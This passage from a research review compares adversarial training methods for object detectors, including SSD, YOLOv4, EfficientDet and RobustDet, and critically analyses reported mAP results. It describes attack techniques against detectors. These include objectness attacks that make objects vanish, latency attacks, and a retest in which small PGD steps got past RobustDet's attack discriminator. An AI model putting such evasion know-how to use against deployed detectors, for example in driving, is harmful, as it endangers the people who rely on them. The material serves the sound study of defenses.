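| Momentum, balanced | 20 | 49.84 | 60.47 | 15.34 | 20.23 |

The most striking result for balancing is on PASCAL VOC with ten steps of PGD, where adaptive weights raised mAP by 9.1 points under the classification attack and by 4.1 under the localization attack. Since mAP rose under both attacks, the weights didn't simply trade protection of one task for protection of the other. Training took 1,167 minutes instead of 1,165, whereas doubling the number of steps took twice as long and helped less.

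That comparison is also the most favourable one. Averaging over the four pairs of detectors that differ in only one respect gives a more modest picture:

| Change | VOC, A_cls | VOC, A_loc | COCO, A_cls | COCO, A_loc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding balancing | +4.8 | +2.3 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| Adding momentum | −0.7 | +6.8 | +10.0 | +10.5 |
| Doubling the steps | +4.0 | +2.6 | +4.1 | +2.7 |

On PASCAL VOC, balancing helped about as much as doubling the number of steps and added almost no computation. Momentum helped only under the localization attack. On MS-COCO, momentum accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and a detector trained without balancing had the best scores under both attacks.

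Balancing the losses did not help consistently, which suggests that scale imbalance was not the main obstacle. On MS-COCO, the larger problem seems to have been finding effective attacks during training. After ten-step PGD training, the detector scored only 1.85 under the classification attack, below the 3.0 that Chen and colleagues measured for an undefended SSD. Training had given the detector practically no protection, so part of the gain from momentum may come from correcting a failed training run.

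The effects behind these averages also vary widely between settings. On PASCAL VOC, adding momentum to balanced PGD lowered the score under the classification attack by 7.0 points with 10 steps but raised it by 0.4 with 20. Doubling the steps of the full method added 8.3 points on PASCAL VOC but subtracted 1.0 on MS-COCO. Long and colleagues give one score for each setting, and without repeated runs it is hard to tell a real interaction between balancing and momentum from chance. The evidence for balancing is fairly good on PASCAL VOC, where it helped in three of the four pairs, and weak on MS-COCO.

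By contrast, training on a balanced attack gave no additional robustness in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' experiment on indoor scenes. Balancing may therefore help only when the dominant loss leaves another task poorly protected, and how often this happens could depend on the detector and the dataset.

The absolute scores in Long and colleagues' tables are also much higher than those in the SSD comparisons. On PASCAL VOC, their detectors had a clean mAP of 76.4 to 77.2 and scored 40 to 60 under attack. Chen and colleagues' undefended SSD had a clean mAP of 75.2, and their adversarially trained detectors scored at most 24.4 under the ten-step classification attack. Either a different design or a weaker test could produce this gap. Dong and colleagues' detector had also appeared quite robust, but Li and colleagues easily evaded it.

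Reweighting needs particularly careful testing. Ghamizi and colleagues' tuned weights seemed to protect depth estimation, but the benefit disappeared under Auto-PGD. Attacking Long and colleagues' detectors with small or adaptive steps on each loss and on their sum would show whether balancing made the detectors more robust or only harder to attack with PGD.

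## The same comparison on YOLO and EfficientDet detectors

Most of the training comparisons so far used SSD, whose loss has two parts. YOLO detectors, which are common in real-time applications such as driving, add a third. When Choi and Tian compared training attacks on YOLOv4, joint training produced more robust detectors than stronger-of-two training, the reverse of Zhang and Wang's result. Chen, Xie and colleagues ran a similar comparison on EfficientDet, whose loss has two parts like SSD's, and found that stronger-of-two training did slightly better. However, they used very weak attacks and did not test the detectors against adversarial images.

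### Objectness

For each candidate box, a YOLO detector outputs four coordinates, a probability for each class, and an objectness score $\hat{C}$ between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all. The confidence of a detection is its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability. A box with low objectness therefore drops out even if its label and position are right. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, give a loss that amounts to

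$$L_{obj} = -\sum_{i \in pos} \log \hat{C}_i \; - \; \lambda \sum_{i \in neg} \log\left(1 - \hat{C}_i\right)$$

where the positives are boxes responsible for a true object, the negatives are all the others, and $\lambda$ is a weight.

YOLO's classification loss includes only positive boxes, whereas SSD's also includes background boxes. A classification attack on YOLO therefore aims only to change the labels of existing objects, while one on SSD aims to make objects vanish or appear, which is much of what an objectness attack does on YOLO.

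Attacks on objectness predate Choi and Tian's work. Chow and colleagues used a ten-step attack with a perturbation budget of about 8 to push every box towards "empty", which cut a YOLOv3's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 83.4 to 0.3. How well such attacks work depends on the detector. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), patches, which are visible patterns that an attacker places in a scene, worked best on YOLOv5 when they targeted objectness and on the two-stage Faster R-CNN when they targeted class scores.

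### How much each attack damages YOLOv4

Choi and Tian used two sets of driving images. KITTI has three classes (cars, cyclists and pedestrians), and they trained on half of its 7,481 labelled images and tested on the other half. COCO_traffic is a part of MS-COCO with eight classes, such as buses and stop signs, and 71,536 training images. The undefended YOLOv4 had a clean mAP of 80.1 on KITTI and 66.1 on COCO_traffic. With ε = 4, the attacks lowered it by the following number of points:

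| Attack | KITTI, 1 step | KITTI, 10 steps | COCO_traffic, 1 step | COCO_traffic, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Localization | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Objectness | 16.9 | 51.7 | 9.7 | 43.9 |
| Joint, all three losses | 13.9 | 51.5 | 9.4 | 43.8 |

The classification and localization attacks hardly hurt the detector, and ten steps did little more damage than one. On an undefended SSD, either attack alone had brought mAP close to zero, although with twice the budget. The missing background boxes probably explain part of the difference.

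They may not explain all of it, because a wrong label still counts as an error. Chow and colleagues' mislabelling attack, which pushed each object towards its least likely class, cut YOLOv3's mAP from 83.4 to 1.7. It used a larger budget, 20 classes and the full loss, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they show that an attacker can change YOLO's labels, so the classification attack on YOLOv4 may just have been poor.

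The joint attack is more informative about conflict. With one step on KITTI, it did 3.0 points less damage than the objectness attack, so the other two losses may have interfered. With ten steps, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. Either the three gradients conflict little over a longer attack, or the objectness gradient is so large that the other two barely affect the sum. The gradient sizes would distinguish these possibilities, but Choi and Tian don't report them.

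The paper's abstract describes the objectness attack as 45.17% more effective on KITTI than attacks based on classification or localization. That figure is the difference in mAP points between the objectness and localization attacks with ten steps and ε = 8. At that setting, the objectness attack lowered mAP by only 0.35 points more than the joint attack.

### Training on the strongest of three attacks

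Choi and Tian begin their argument for using objectness in training with a t-SNE map of attacks on one KITTI image. The classification and localization attacks form separate groups, and the objectness attacks lie between them and partly overlap both. Choi and Tian infer that an attack on classification or localization alone will probably not affect the other task, while an objectness attack is more likely to affect everything.

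The map supports this only weakly, for the same reasons as Zhang and Wang's map. Choi and Tian acknowledge that the gap between the two groups doesn't rule out an attack on both tasks. A simpler explanation for the objectness attack's strength is that a box disappears when it loses its objectness score, whatever its label and position.

Their training algorithm extends stronger-of-two training to three losses, using one-step attacks with ε = 4. Unlike the original, it updates the weights on the clean image as well as the selected attack. Choi and Tian compared this with six other ways of training and tested all the detectors with ten steps and ε = 4. Their step size, a quarter of the budget, is the one that Li and colleagues found most damaging. The mAP scores, in percent, were:

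| Training images | KITTI, objectness attack | KITTI, joint attack | COCO_traffic, objectness attack | COCO_traffic, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 28.4 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| Classification attacks | 39.3 | 39.7 | 31.7 | 31.6 |
| Localization attacks | 37.9 | 37.6 | 33.2 | 32.1 |
| Stronger of those two | 36.1 | 35.9 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| Objectness attacks | 49.4 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
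| Joint attacks | 39.7 | 40.7 | 34.6 | 33.4 |
| Strongest of three | 42.3 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 33.6 |

Joint training beat stronger-of-two training in all four tests, by 3.5 and 4.7 points on KITTI and by 1.3 and 0.2 on COCO_traffic. On KITTI, stronger-of-two training also did worse than training on either of its two attacks alone.

### Less conflict, or a missing loss?

Choi and Tian suggest that objectness training helps because it eases the conflict between task gradients, and that this conflict is more serious on KITTI. They show a map for only one KITTI image and none for COCO_traffic, so the difference between the datasets is a guess. That guess also fits the scores poorly. If conflict weakened the joint attack, stronger-of-two training should have gained the most where the conflict was worst, but on KITTI it fell furthest behind joint training.

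Choi and Tian's answer is that training against one of two very different attacks may reduce robustness to the other, which would be a form of parameter competition. Testing this would require attacking each trained detector through its classification and localization losses separately. They tested the trained detectors only with the objectness and joint attacks, because the classification and localization attacks had done so little damage.

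A simpler explanation is that stronger-of-two training leaves out the objectness loss, which the test attacks exploit. On KITTI, all three methods that included objectness attacks, alone or in a sum, beat all three adversarial methods that did not. The pattern is less clear on COCO_traffic, where training on objectness attacks alone did about as well as stronger-of-two training. Training on the strongest of three attacks did best there, but it beat joint training by only 0.2 points in each test, so separating the gradients added almost nothing. Most of the gain over stronger-of-two training thus came from including objectness.

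Under objectness attacks on KITTI, the two detectors differ by about 7 points, though they should have been about equally robust if the strongest-of-three rule had nearly always chosen the objectness attack. The rule may often have chosen another attack, because it picks the one that raises the total loss most, which isn't necessarily the one that lowers mAP most. With fewer than 4,000 training images and apparently one run per method, some of the gap could also be chance. Choi and Tian don't report how often each attack was chosen, or the trained detectors' clean mAP.

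*Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful test of the missing-loss explanation. It studies latency attacks, which fill an image with false objects so that non-maximum suppression takes too long. The change a latency attack made to a detector's output had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 with the change from an objectness attack, but at most 0.2 with the change from a classification attack. Training that includes objectness should therefore have a clear advantage against latency attacks.

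Neither method had a consistent advantage. Wang and colleagues compared stronger-of-two training with Choi and Tian's objectness method across three YOLO versions, three datasets and three latency attacks. Stronger-of-two training had the higher mAP in 18 of the 27 comparisons, although the objectness method scored 0.3 points higher on average. Its largest gain, 9.4 points, was on YOLOv8, which has no separate objectness output and uses its class scores to indicate whether an object is present. Both methods trained with ε = 1, so the results may not apply to larger perturbation budgets.

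Wang and colleagues' own method also attacks only the objectness loss, but it concentrates its changes on the background, where false objects are easiest to create. It beat both other methods in all 27 comparisons. On the small YOLOv3 with PASCAL VOC, it scored 42.8 under one latency attack, compared with 32.4 for the objectness method and 32.3 for stronger-of-two training. The part of the image an attack changes can therefore matter more than the loss it targets.

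### Joint training on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN

One earlier comparison favours stronger-of-two training. Xu, Huang and Pan (2020), in *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, trained detectors on equal shares of clean and attacked images, with attacks of one to three steps. Each step was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 levels out of 255. They tested with a budget of about 8 and averaged the scores over attacks of 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps. The mAP scores, in percent, were:

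| Detector, dataset, training steps | Clean, joint | Clean, stronger of two | Attacked, joint | Attacked, stronger of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC, 1 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 |
| YOLOv3, VOC, 2 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
| YOLOv3, VOC, 3 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 20.1 | 20.6 |
| YOLOv3, COCO, 1 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC, 1 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC, 2 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 23.6 | 24.7 |
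| Faster R-CNN, VOC, 3 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 13.7 | 17.3 |

On PASCAL VOC, stronger-of-two training was more robust in all six pairs. On YOLOv3 the gain was about a point or less, and clean mAP fell by 0.6 to 2.3 points. On Faster R-CNN the gains reached 3.6 points with no meaningful loss in clean mAP, which makes them the best evidence for separate attacks on detectors other than SSD. However, Faster R-CNN's robustness rises from 7.4 to 23.6 and then falls to 13.7 as the number of joint training steps increases. If one extra step can change the result by 10 points or more, the runs may be too unstable for a gain of about 3 points to be reliable.

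Xu, Huang and Pan offer another reason for the large fall in clean mAP in Zhang and Wang's 2019 experiments. In their own tests without clean training images, a smaller budget for the one-step attacks improved both clean and robust scores. They suspect that large single steps cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist one-step attacks but few others. If so, the budget and the lack of clean images held back those detectors, and conflict between the tasks may have played no part.

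### Det-AdvProp

Chen, Xie and colleagues instead used adversarial images to improve a detector's performance on ordinary photographs. Their method, Det-AdvProp, uses these altered copies of the training images as data augmentation, for which a budget of ε = 1 is enough. It is based on AdvProp, an earlier method for image classifiers.

AdvProp adds a second set of batch normalization layers for attacked images and shares the rest of the network between clean and attacked images. A batch normalization layer rescales each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch, and it keeps running averages for use on new images. Features of clean and attacked images have different means and spreads, so averages over a mixture may suit neither. AdvProp discards the second set after training, so the finished detector is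 no larger or slower.

Det-AdvProp trains on each clean image and the stronger of two attacks on it, one against classification and one against localization. It uses separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images. Chen, Xie and colleagues also tried a variant that trains on both attacks, with a third set of normalization layers so that each type of attack has its own.

They tested on MS-COCO and on COCO-C, which contains the same test images after 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity. EfficientDet comes in sizes from D0 to D5. The table gives mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, on clean and corrupted images:

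| Training images | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 46.8 / 28.8 | 49.3 / 30.1 | 51.3 / 31.4 |
| Clean and localization attacks | 47.1 / 30.0 | 49.6 / 31.7 | 51.6 / 33.1 |
| Clean and classification attacks | 47.2 / 30.5 | 49.6 / 32.6 | 51.7 / 33.6 |
| Clean and joint attacks | 47.1 / 30.4 | 49.6 / 32.7 | 51.6 / 33.4 |
| Clean and both attacks, three-way | 46.7 / 30.6 | 49.2 / 32.5 | 51.3 / 33.5 |
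| Clean and stronger of two | 47.6 / 30.8 | 49.8 / 32.8 | 51.8 / 33.7 |

Stronger-of-two selection had the highest score in every column, which would be unlikely if the choice of attack made no difference. But the differences are small. It led the joint attack by 0.2 to 0.5 points on clean images and by 0.1 to 0.4 on corrupted ones. Chen, Xie and colleagues give one score per setting, without repeated runs. They also used non-targeted attacks throughout, the type that had given their method the best clean mAP on these three detectors.

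### Do the joint gradients cancel?

Chen, Xie and colleagues note that the joint attack's scores lie between those of the classification and localization attacks, and take this as confirmation that the two gradients may conflict. However, mixing two attacks could easily give an intermediate result even if their gradients agreed at most pixels. The pattern also fails for D4 on corrupted images, where the joint attack scored 32.7, above both the classification attack (32.6) and the localization attack (31.7).

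Training on the joint attack produced 80% to 96% of the improvement on corrupted images that stronger-of-two selection produced. The improvement should have been small if cancellation had left the joint attack weak. For all three detectors, the joint score on corrupted images was closer to the classification score than to the localization score. This would happen if the classification gradient dominated the sum, so scale imbalance fits the results at least as well as cancellation does.

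On clean images, training with the joint attack kept only 0.3 points of the 0.5 to 0.8 point gain. Part of that gain comes from longer training, because Det-AdvProp takes about three times the computation of ordinary training. With three times as many passes through the data, an ordinary D3 rose from 46.8 to 47.0, close to the 47.1 for joint attacks but below the 47.6 for stronger-of-two selection.

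The three-way variant separates the two attacks most fully, so it should have done well if mixing them were the main problem. Compared with the joint attack, it scored slightly higher on corrupted images for D3 and D5, lower for D4, and lower on clean images for all three. Chen, Xie and colleagues suggest that two extra sets of layers constrain the detector too much. The cause could also be that this variant trains on two attacked images for every clean one. Halving the weight of the attacked images would distinguish between the two explanations.

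They also tried targeted attacks, which push the detector towards chosen wrong labels. When the attacks changed the labels only of default boxes that cover objects, training on them gave almost the same result as ordinary training, even with ε = 5. Training on the attacks helped only when they also targeted background boxes. This is consistent with the weakness of YOLOv4's classification attack, which leaves out the background. EfficientDet has no separate objectness score, so its classification loss has to distinguish objects from background, as SSD's does.

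### Robustness to attacks

Resistance to blur or snow is not resistance to an attacker, and Chen, Xie and colleagues' comparison covers only the first. Xu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation*, tested Det-AdvProp against joint attacks with ε = 8. Their results for one detector, GFLV2 with a 34-layer backbone, on PASCAL VOC were typical. The scores are again averages over IoU thresholds:

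| Training | Clean | Attacked, mean of 1, 2 and 4 steps | Attacked, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 53.9 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| Joint attacks | 53.1 | 13.7 | 7.4 |
| Stronger of two | 53.4 | 14.4 | 8.7 |
| Det-AdvProp | 55.8 | 10.3 | 3.3 |

Det-AdvProp had the best clean score in this group, but it was no more robust than ordinary training against four-step attacks. It was also no more robust on two smaller detectors, where the two methods differed by 0.3 points or less. On MS-COCO, however, it led by 0.5 to 2.1 points against the strongest attacks. An advantage on corrupted photographs is therefore a poor predictor of adversarial robustness.

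On PASCAL VOC, using separate normalization for clean and attacked images changed the three detectors' scores several times as much as the choice of attack did. Replacing joint attacks, which mix the two task gradients, with stronger-of-two selection raised the mean robust score by 0.2 to 0.7 points and changed the clean score by at most 0.3. Det-AdvProp keeps the selection rule and adds separate normalization, which raised the clean score by 2.0 to 2.7 points and lowered the robust score by 2.6 to 4.1.

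Separate normalization doesn't help with every kind of altered image. In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) used a second set of normalization layers for images with strong ordinary augmentation. They were surprised that using statistics from clean images alone at test time did not improve performance. Det-AdvProp's benefit may therefore depend on something particular to adversarial images, not just on a mismatch between training and test images.

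## Competition between clean and adversarial images as a rival explanation

Det-AdvProp improved clean mAP by giving clean and adversarial images separate normalization layers. Dong and colleagues separate the two kinds of image much further. They see parameter competition between clean and adversarial images as the main obstacle to robust detectors, and conflict between classification and localization as at most secondary.

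"Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector" starts from the accuracy that detectors lose on clean images after adversarial training. It reports a clean mAP of 77.5 for a standard SSD and quotes 48.0 for stronger-of-two training, a drop of nearly 30 points. According to the paper, robust image classifiers usually lose only a little accuracy on clean images. The paper's term for this combination of low clean mAP and limited robustness is the "detection robustness bottleneck".

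The 30-point drop is an overestimate. The score of 48.0 comes from Zhang and Wang, whose own standard SSD scored 72.1, so the drop was 24.1 points. In Li and colleagues' retraining, it was 20.9. Xu and colleagues included clean images in training and used attacks a quarter as large. Their detectors trained on the stronger of two attacks lost only 2.7 to 4.3 points at the same IoU threshold, though such mild attacks probably also produce less robustness.

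Nearly every study finds that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy to some degree, and this happens in image classifiers as well as detectors. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists two common explanations, neither of which requires a second task such as localization. Accuracy and robustness may be incompatible for some kinds of data, as in Tsipras and colleagues' classification problem. Alternatively, networks may rely on features that predict the class well but change under tiny perturbations, so giving up those features lowers clean accuracy.

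### Training on one batch and testing on another

Dong and colleagues looked for this competition in an SSD that had already undergone stronger-of-two training. They recorded its loss on one batch of images, trained it for five steps on a different batch, and recorded the loss on the first batch again. According to their supplement, they repeated this 3,000 times with random batches, attacked both losses, and generated the adversarial images before the five steps.

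Training on clean images lowered the loss on most other clean images but raised it on most adversarial images. Training on adversarial images raised the loss on most clean images, and this effect was larger than the harm that clean training did to adversarial images.

Zhang and Wang don't report the most important control, which is the loss on adversarial images after training on other adversarial images. If adversarial training had already brought the detector close to a minimum of its adversarial loss, a step in almost any direction would raise that loss. Clean loss could still fall, because their algorithm never trains on clean images. In that case, adversarial loss could rise after training on clean images without any special competition between the two kinds of image.

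The rise in clean loss after adversarial training is better evidence. Near a minimum of the adversarial loss, further adversarial steps are mostly noise, which should raise the clean loss about as often as it lowers it. But five steps on a single batch could also overfit to that batch and worsen performance on all other images, which the missing control would also reveal.

### Gradient entanglement

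For their other diagnostic, Dong and colleagues compared parameter gradients layer by layer. If $g_1$ is the gradient from clean images and $g_2$ the gradient from adversarial images, the entanglement is

$$R = \frac{g_1^{T} g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}$$

They reason that a robust detector has already learned the features that clean and adversarial images share. Anything it still has to learn about each kind should involve different weights, so the two gradients should be nearly perpendicular and $R$ close to zero. In the detector with stronger-of-two training, $R$ was high in many layers and sometimes negative in the first few.

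The size of $R$ is hard to interpret because $R$ equals the cosine of the angle between the gradients multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. With the vectors used earlier, $g_1 = (3, -1, 2)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 2, 1)$, $R$ is −0.5. Swapping the two gradients gives −0.21, and making $g_1$ ten times as long gives −5, although the angle is the same in all three cases.

The sign of $R$ is more useful, and it partly contradicts Dong and colleagues' reading. When $R$ is positive, a step on one kind of image also lowers the loss on the other, to first order, so high positive values indicate cooperation. Only the negative values in the early layers indicate competition, and they mean an angle of more than 90 degrees, not the "completely opposite" directions that Dong and colleagues describe.

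The sum of $g_1^T g_2$ over the whole network determines how a small step on one kind of image affects the other, so whether the early layers matter depends on that sum. Dong and colleagues divide each layer's value by that layer's gradient length, so their values can't be added directly. Comparing two batches of clean images would also have shown how much entanglement is normal.

### Is the competition worse in classification?

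Dong and colleagues conclude that clean and adversarial images compete more strongly in classification than in localization, because classification attacks raise the classification loss much more than localization attacks raise the localization loss. They add that the damage extends beyond classification, since class scores help decide which boxes the detector keeps.

However, the two losses measure different things, so a larger rise in one does not necessarily mean more serious errors. For example, doubling the weight of one loss would double its measured rise.

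mAP scores avoid this problem and suggest that classification is more fragile. In Li and colleagues' tests, an SSD with stronger-of-two training scored about half as high under the classification attack as under the localization attack. The gap was smaller in Dong and colleagues' own tests. Their per-class results for this kind of detector average 31.0 under the classification attack and 32.4 under the localization attack, and the localization attack did more damage in 8 of the 20 classes.

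But a task can be easy to attack without interfering with anything else the network learns. Locating the competition in classification would have required repeating the batch experiment for each loss separately. That experiment used attacks on both losses, so its results can't show whether one task suffers more, or whether training against one kind of attack harms resistance to the other.

### RobustDet

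Dong and colleagues built a detector, RobustDet, that processes clean and adversarial images with different weights. A small network, the image discriminator, looks at the image and outputs $M$ probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$. RobustDet stores $M$ versions of each convolution kernel, the small filter that a layer slides over its input, and combines them:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i \,\theta_i$$

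Images that look clean therefore get a different mixture of kernels from images that look attacked. An attacker may also try to fool the discriminator, so the discriminator's training loss pushes its outputs for clean and attacked images apart by a fixed margin.

A second version adds feature reconstruction. Partway through the backbone, the detector predicts a mean and a spread for each feature and draws a random sample from that distribution. During training, another network learns to rebuild the clean image from the sample, even when the input was an attacked image. This encourages the detector to give a clean image and its attacked copy similar features.

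In the official code, IrisRainbowNeko's *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector (RobustDet)*, the training command selects stronger-of-two attacks and starts from an SSD with a clean mAP of 77.43. RobustDet is thus an addition to stronger-of-two training, and a comparison between the two could have isolated the effect of the separate weights. The published comparison on PASCAL VOC doesn't do so, because Zhang and Wang's detector started from random weights. Even so, the reported gains were very large. The table also gives Li and colleagues' later retest:

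| Detector | Clean | A_cls | A_loc | Clean, retest | A_cls, retest | A_loc, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Stronger of two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| RobustDet with reconstruction | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | – | – | – |

In the original tests, RobustDet seemed to remove the trade-off almost entirely. The difference in starting detectors could explain a few points of clean mAP, but not RobustDet's 27-point lead. Dong and colleagues reported similar gains on two other detectors. On Faster R-CNN, for example, RobustDet scored 67.9 on clean images and 26.5 under the classification attack, compared with 53.7 and 8.8 for stronger-of-two training.

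### The retest

Li and colleagues ran RobustDet's released code and trained weights with the same perturbation budget, ε = 8, and changed only the attack's step size, from ε to ε/4. RobustDet's score under the classification attack fell from 41.5 to 0.7, below that of a standard SSD. This row of the table compares two attacks on the same detector, while the other rows compare different trained detectors.

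RobustDet's discriminator recognized only large perturbations, and an attack could get past it by taking several small steps. The likely reason is that the discriminator still classifies the image as clean after one small step, so RobustDet keeps using its clean kernels and the attack continues against them. Those kernels are about as fragile as an ordinary SSD's. Large steps push most pixel values straight to the edge of the perturbation budget, which probably leaves a pattern that a discriminator can learn to detect.

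Li and colleagues call their attack adaptive because its gradients pass through the whole detector, including the discriminator. The attack had no extra term designed to fool the discriminator, but the scores were so low that it hardly needed one. The clean score of 75.4 matches the version without feature reconstruction, so the version with reconstruction may not have been tested against this attack. Reconstruction had added 4.4 points under the original classification attack, which is little reason to expect it to help against a stronger one.

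Recent work still cites the original figures. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes RobustDet as better on both clean and adversarial images than training on the stronger of two attacks.

The failure also changes how to interpret RobustDet's diagnostics. Dong and colleagues found that its clean and adversarial gradients were almost perpendicular, and that training on one kind of image changed the loss on the other by less than 0.1 on average. They took this as a sign that separating the weights had resolved the competition. But a network that sends two recognizable kinds of image through different kernels would give these results whether or not it was robust.

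The measurements on the detector with stronger-of-two training are still valid, since that detector does resist strong attacks to some extent. They are evidence that some competition exists, but there is no evidence that removing it makes a detector more robust.

### Self-knowledge distillation

Clean and adversarial images can also share all their weights while training ties their features together. Xu and colleagues do this with self-knowledge distillation. They keep a frozen copy of the detector from before adversarial training (the teacher) and fine-tune another copy (the student). If $S$ and $T$ are the features that student and teacher compute, an earlier method by Xu, Huang and Pan reduces two distances:

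$$L_1 = \|S(x_{adv}) - T(x_{clean})\|, \qquad L_2 = \|S(x_{adv}) - S(x_{clean})\|$$

The student's features for an attacked image thus have two targets. The teacher's features are fixed, but the student's own clean features drift during training. Xu and colleagues suspect that the two targets compete, and they add a third distance to hold them together:

$$L_3 = \|S(x_{clean}) - T(x_{clean})\|$$

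By the triangle inequality, $L_1 \le L_2 + L_3$, so reducing $L_2$ and $L_3$ also limits $L_1$. The conflict they have in mind is between two distillation targets, which differs from both task conflict and the competition between clean and adversarial images that Dong and colleagues describe. The distillation results are still relevant to that competition, because $L_3$ pulls the student's clean features towards those of a detector that isn't robust. If clean and adversarial images competed strongly for the weights, this should reduce robustness.

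It cost very little. The table gives clean mAP and mAP under attack on PASCAL VOC, averaged over IoU thresholds. The attacks use ε = 8, and the scores are means over one, two and four steps:

| Training | GFLV1, 18 layers | GFLV2, 18 layers | GFLV2, 34 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50.6 / 5.0 | 51.1 / 5.9 | 54.9 / 7.2 |
| Stronger of two | 49.0 / 10.5 | 48.7 / 10.7 | 53.4 / 14.4 |
| Joint, with $L_1$ and $L_2$ | 50.4 / 10.9 | 50.8 / 11.8 | 54.9 / 15.0 |
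| Joint, with all three | 51.5 / 11.0 | 52.2 / 12.4 | 56.1 / 14.8 |

Adding $L_3$ raised clean mAP by 1.1 to 1.4 points and changed mAP under attack by −0.2 to +0.6 points. The full method also beat stronger-of-two training on both scores for all three detectors, although it used plain joint attacks. In these experiments, how the detector related clean images to attacked ones mattered more than separating the task gradients.

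However, the clean gain may have little to do with competition. Fine-tuning the teacher on clean images alone lowered its clean mAP by 1.0 to 1.2 points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Keeping the student close to the teacher could have prevented that loss. The attacks used to test robustness were also weak, with at most four steps on PASCAL VOC, so these detectors may be less robust than they appear.

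It also matters which features are pulled towards which. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, a 2024 paper on classifiers, explains why with a single linear layer. If the layer's weights are $W$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the features from $z$ to $z + W^T\delta$. Pulling the attacked features towards the clean ones shrinks $W^T\delta$, the network's response to the attack. Pulling the clean features towards the attacked ones instead contaminates the clean features with that response, which sets the clean and adversarial objectives against each other. Xu and colleagues avoid this by blocking the gradient through the clean features in $L_2$. Some competition between clean and adversarial images may therefore come from the design of the loss rather than a limit on what the network can learn.

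### Adjusting the update by the angle between gradients

Evidence from classifiers can show whether this competition occurs without a localization task. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measure it with the parameter gradients of the clean loss, $g_c$, and the adversarial loss, $g_a$ (here $g_c$ stands for "clean", not "classification"):

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\left(1 - \cos(g_c, g_a)\right)$$

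They prove an upper bound on $\mu$ that grows with the square of the perturbation budget. The reason is easy to see from the identity

$$\|g_a - g_c\|^2 = \left(\|g_a\| - \|g_c\|\right)^2 + 2\mu$$

so $\mu$ is at most half the squared distance between the gradients. With no perturbation the two gradients are the same and $\mu$ is zero. A larger budget lets them move further apart, but an upper bound doesn't prove that they do. In measurements on CIFAR10 and the similar CIFAR100, Xue and colleagues found the conflict in every setting they tried. Since $\mu$ also contains the gradient lengths, it can be large even when the cosine is positive and each update helps both losses.

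The method of Xue and colleagues resembles the gradient projection used in multi-task learning. It sets a target cosine $\gamma$, usually 0.8 or 0.9. If the cosine between the clean gradient $g_c$ and the adversarial gradient $g_a$ is above the target, the update uses $g_c$ alone. Otherwise it adds just enough of $g_c$ to $g_a$ for their sum to have a cosine of $\gamma$ with $g_c$. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and two perpendicular gradients of length 1, the update is $g_a + 1.33\,g_c$. The rule therefore favours clean accuracy. It also doesn't handle the extreme case used to motivate it, in which the two gradients are exact opposites. The update is then zero, as it is with the plain sum.

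On CIFAR10 the reported gains are striking. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a small network after ordinary adversarial training, which weighted the two losses equally, and after the conflict-aware version:

| Test | Budget ε | Ordinary | Conflict-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 82.4 | 86.6 |
| PGD | 8 | 47.0 | 74.4 |
| Auto-PGD | 8 | 40.0 | 63.0 |
| Targeted FAB | 8 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
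| PGD | 32 | 38.8 | 70.3 |
| Auto-PGD | 32 | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Targeted FAB | 32 | 45.1 | 40.4 |

Some of this is probably gradient masking. Quadrupling the budget should make PGD far more damaging, yet the conflict-aware network lost only 4.1 more points. Targeted FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, cut accuracy at the same large budget to 40.4%, so PGD failed on many images that could be successfully attacked. Under targeted FAB, the method led by 3.2 points at ε = 8 but trailed by 4.7 at ε = 32. Its gains were also smaller on CIFAR100, where the tests included a stronger combination of attacks.

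Xue and colleagues' measurements make it plausible that clean and adversarial images compete in a network with only one task. It is much less certain whether correcting the angle between the gradients from the two kinds of image produces real robustness, for much the same reason as with RobustDet.

### Separating the two explanations

Competition between clean and adversarial images could explain why all of Zhang and Wang's robust detectors have low clean mAP, but it can't readily explain why joint training did so much worse than stronger-of-two training under the classification attack. Their algorithm trains only on attacked images, so no update on clean images can undo what the detector has learned from attacked ones.

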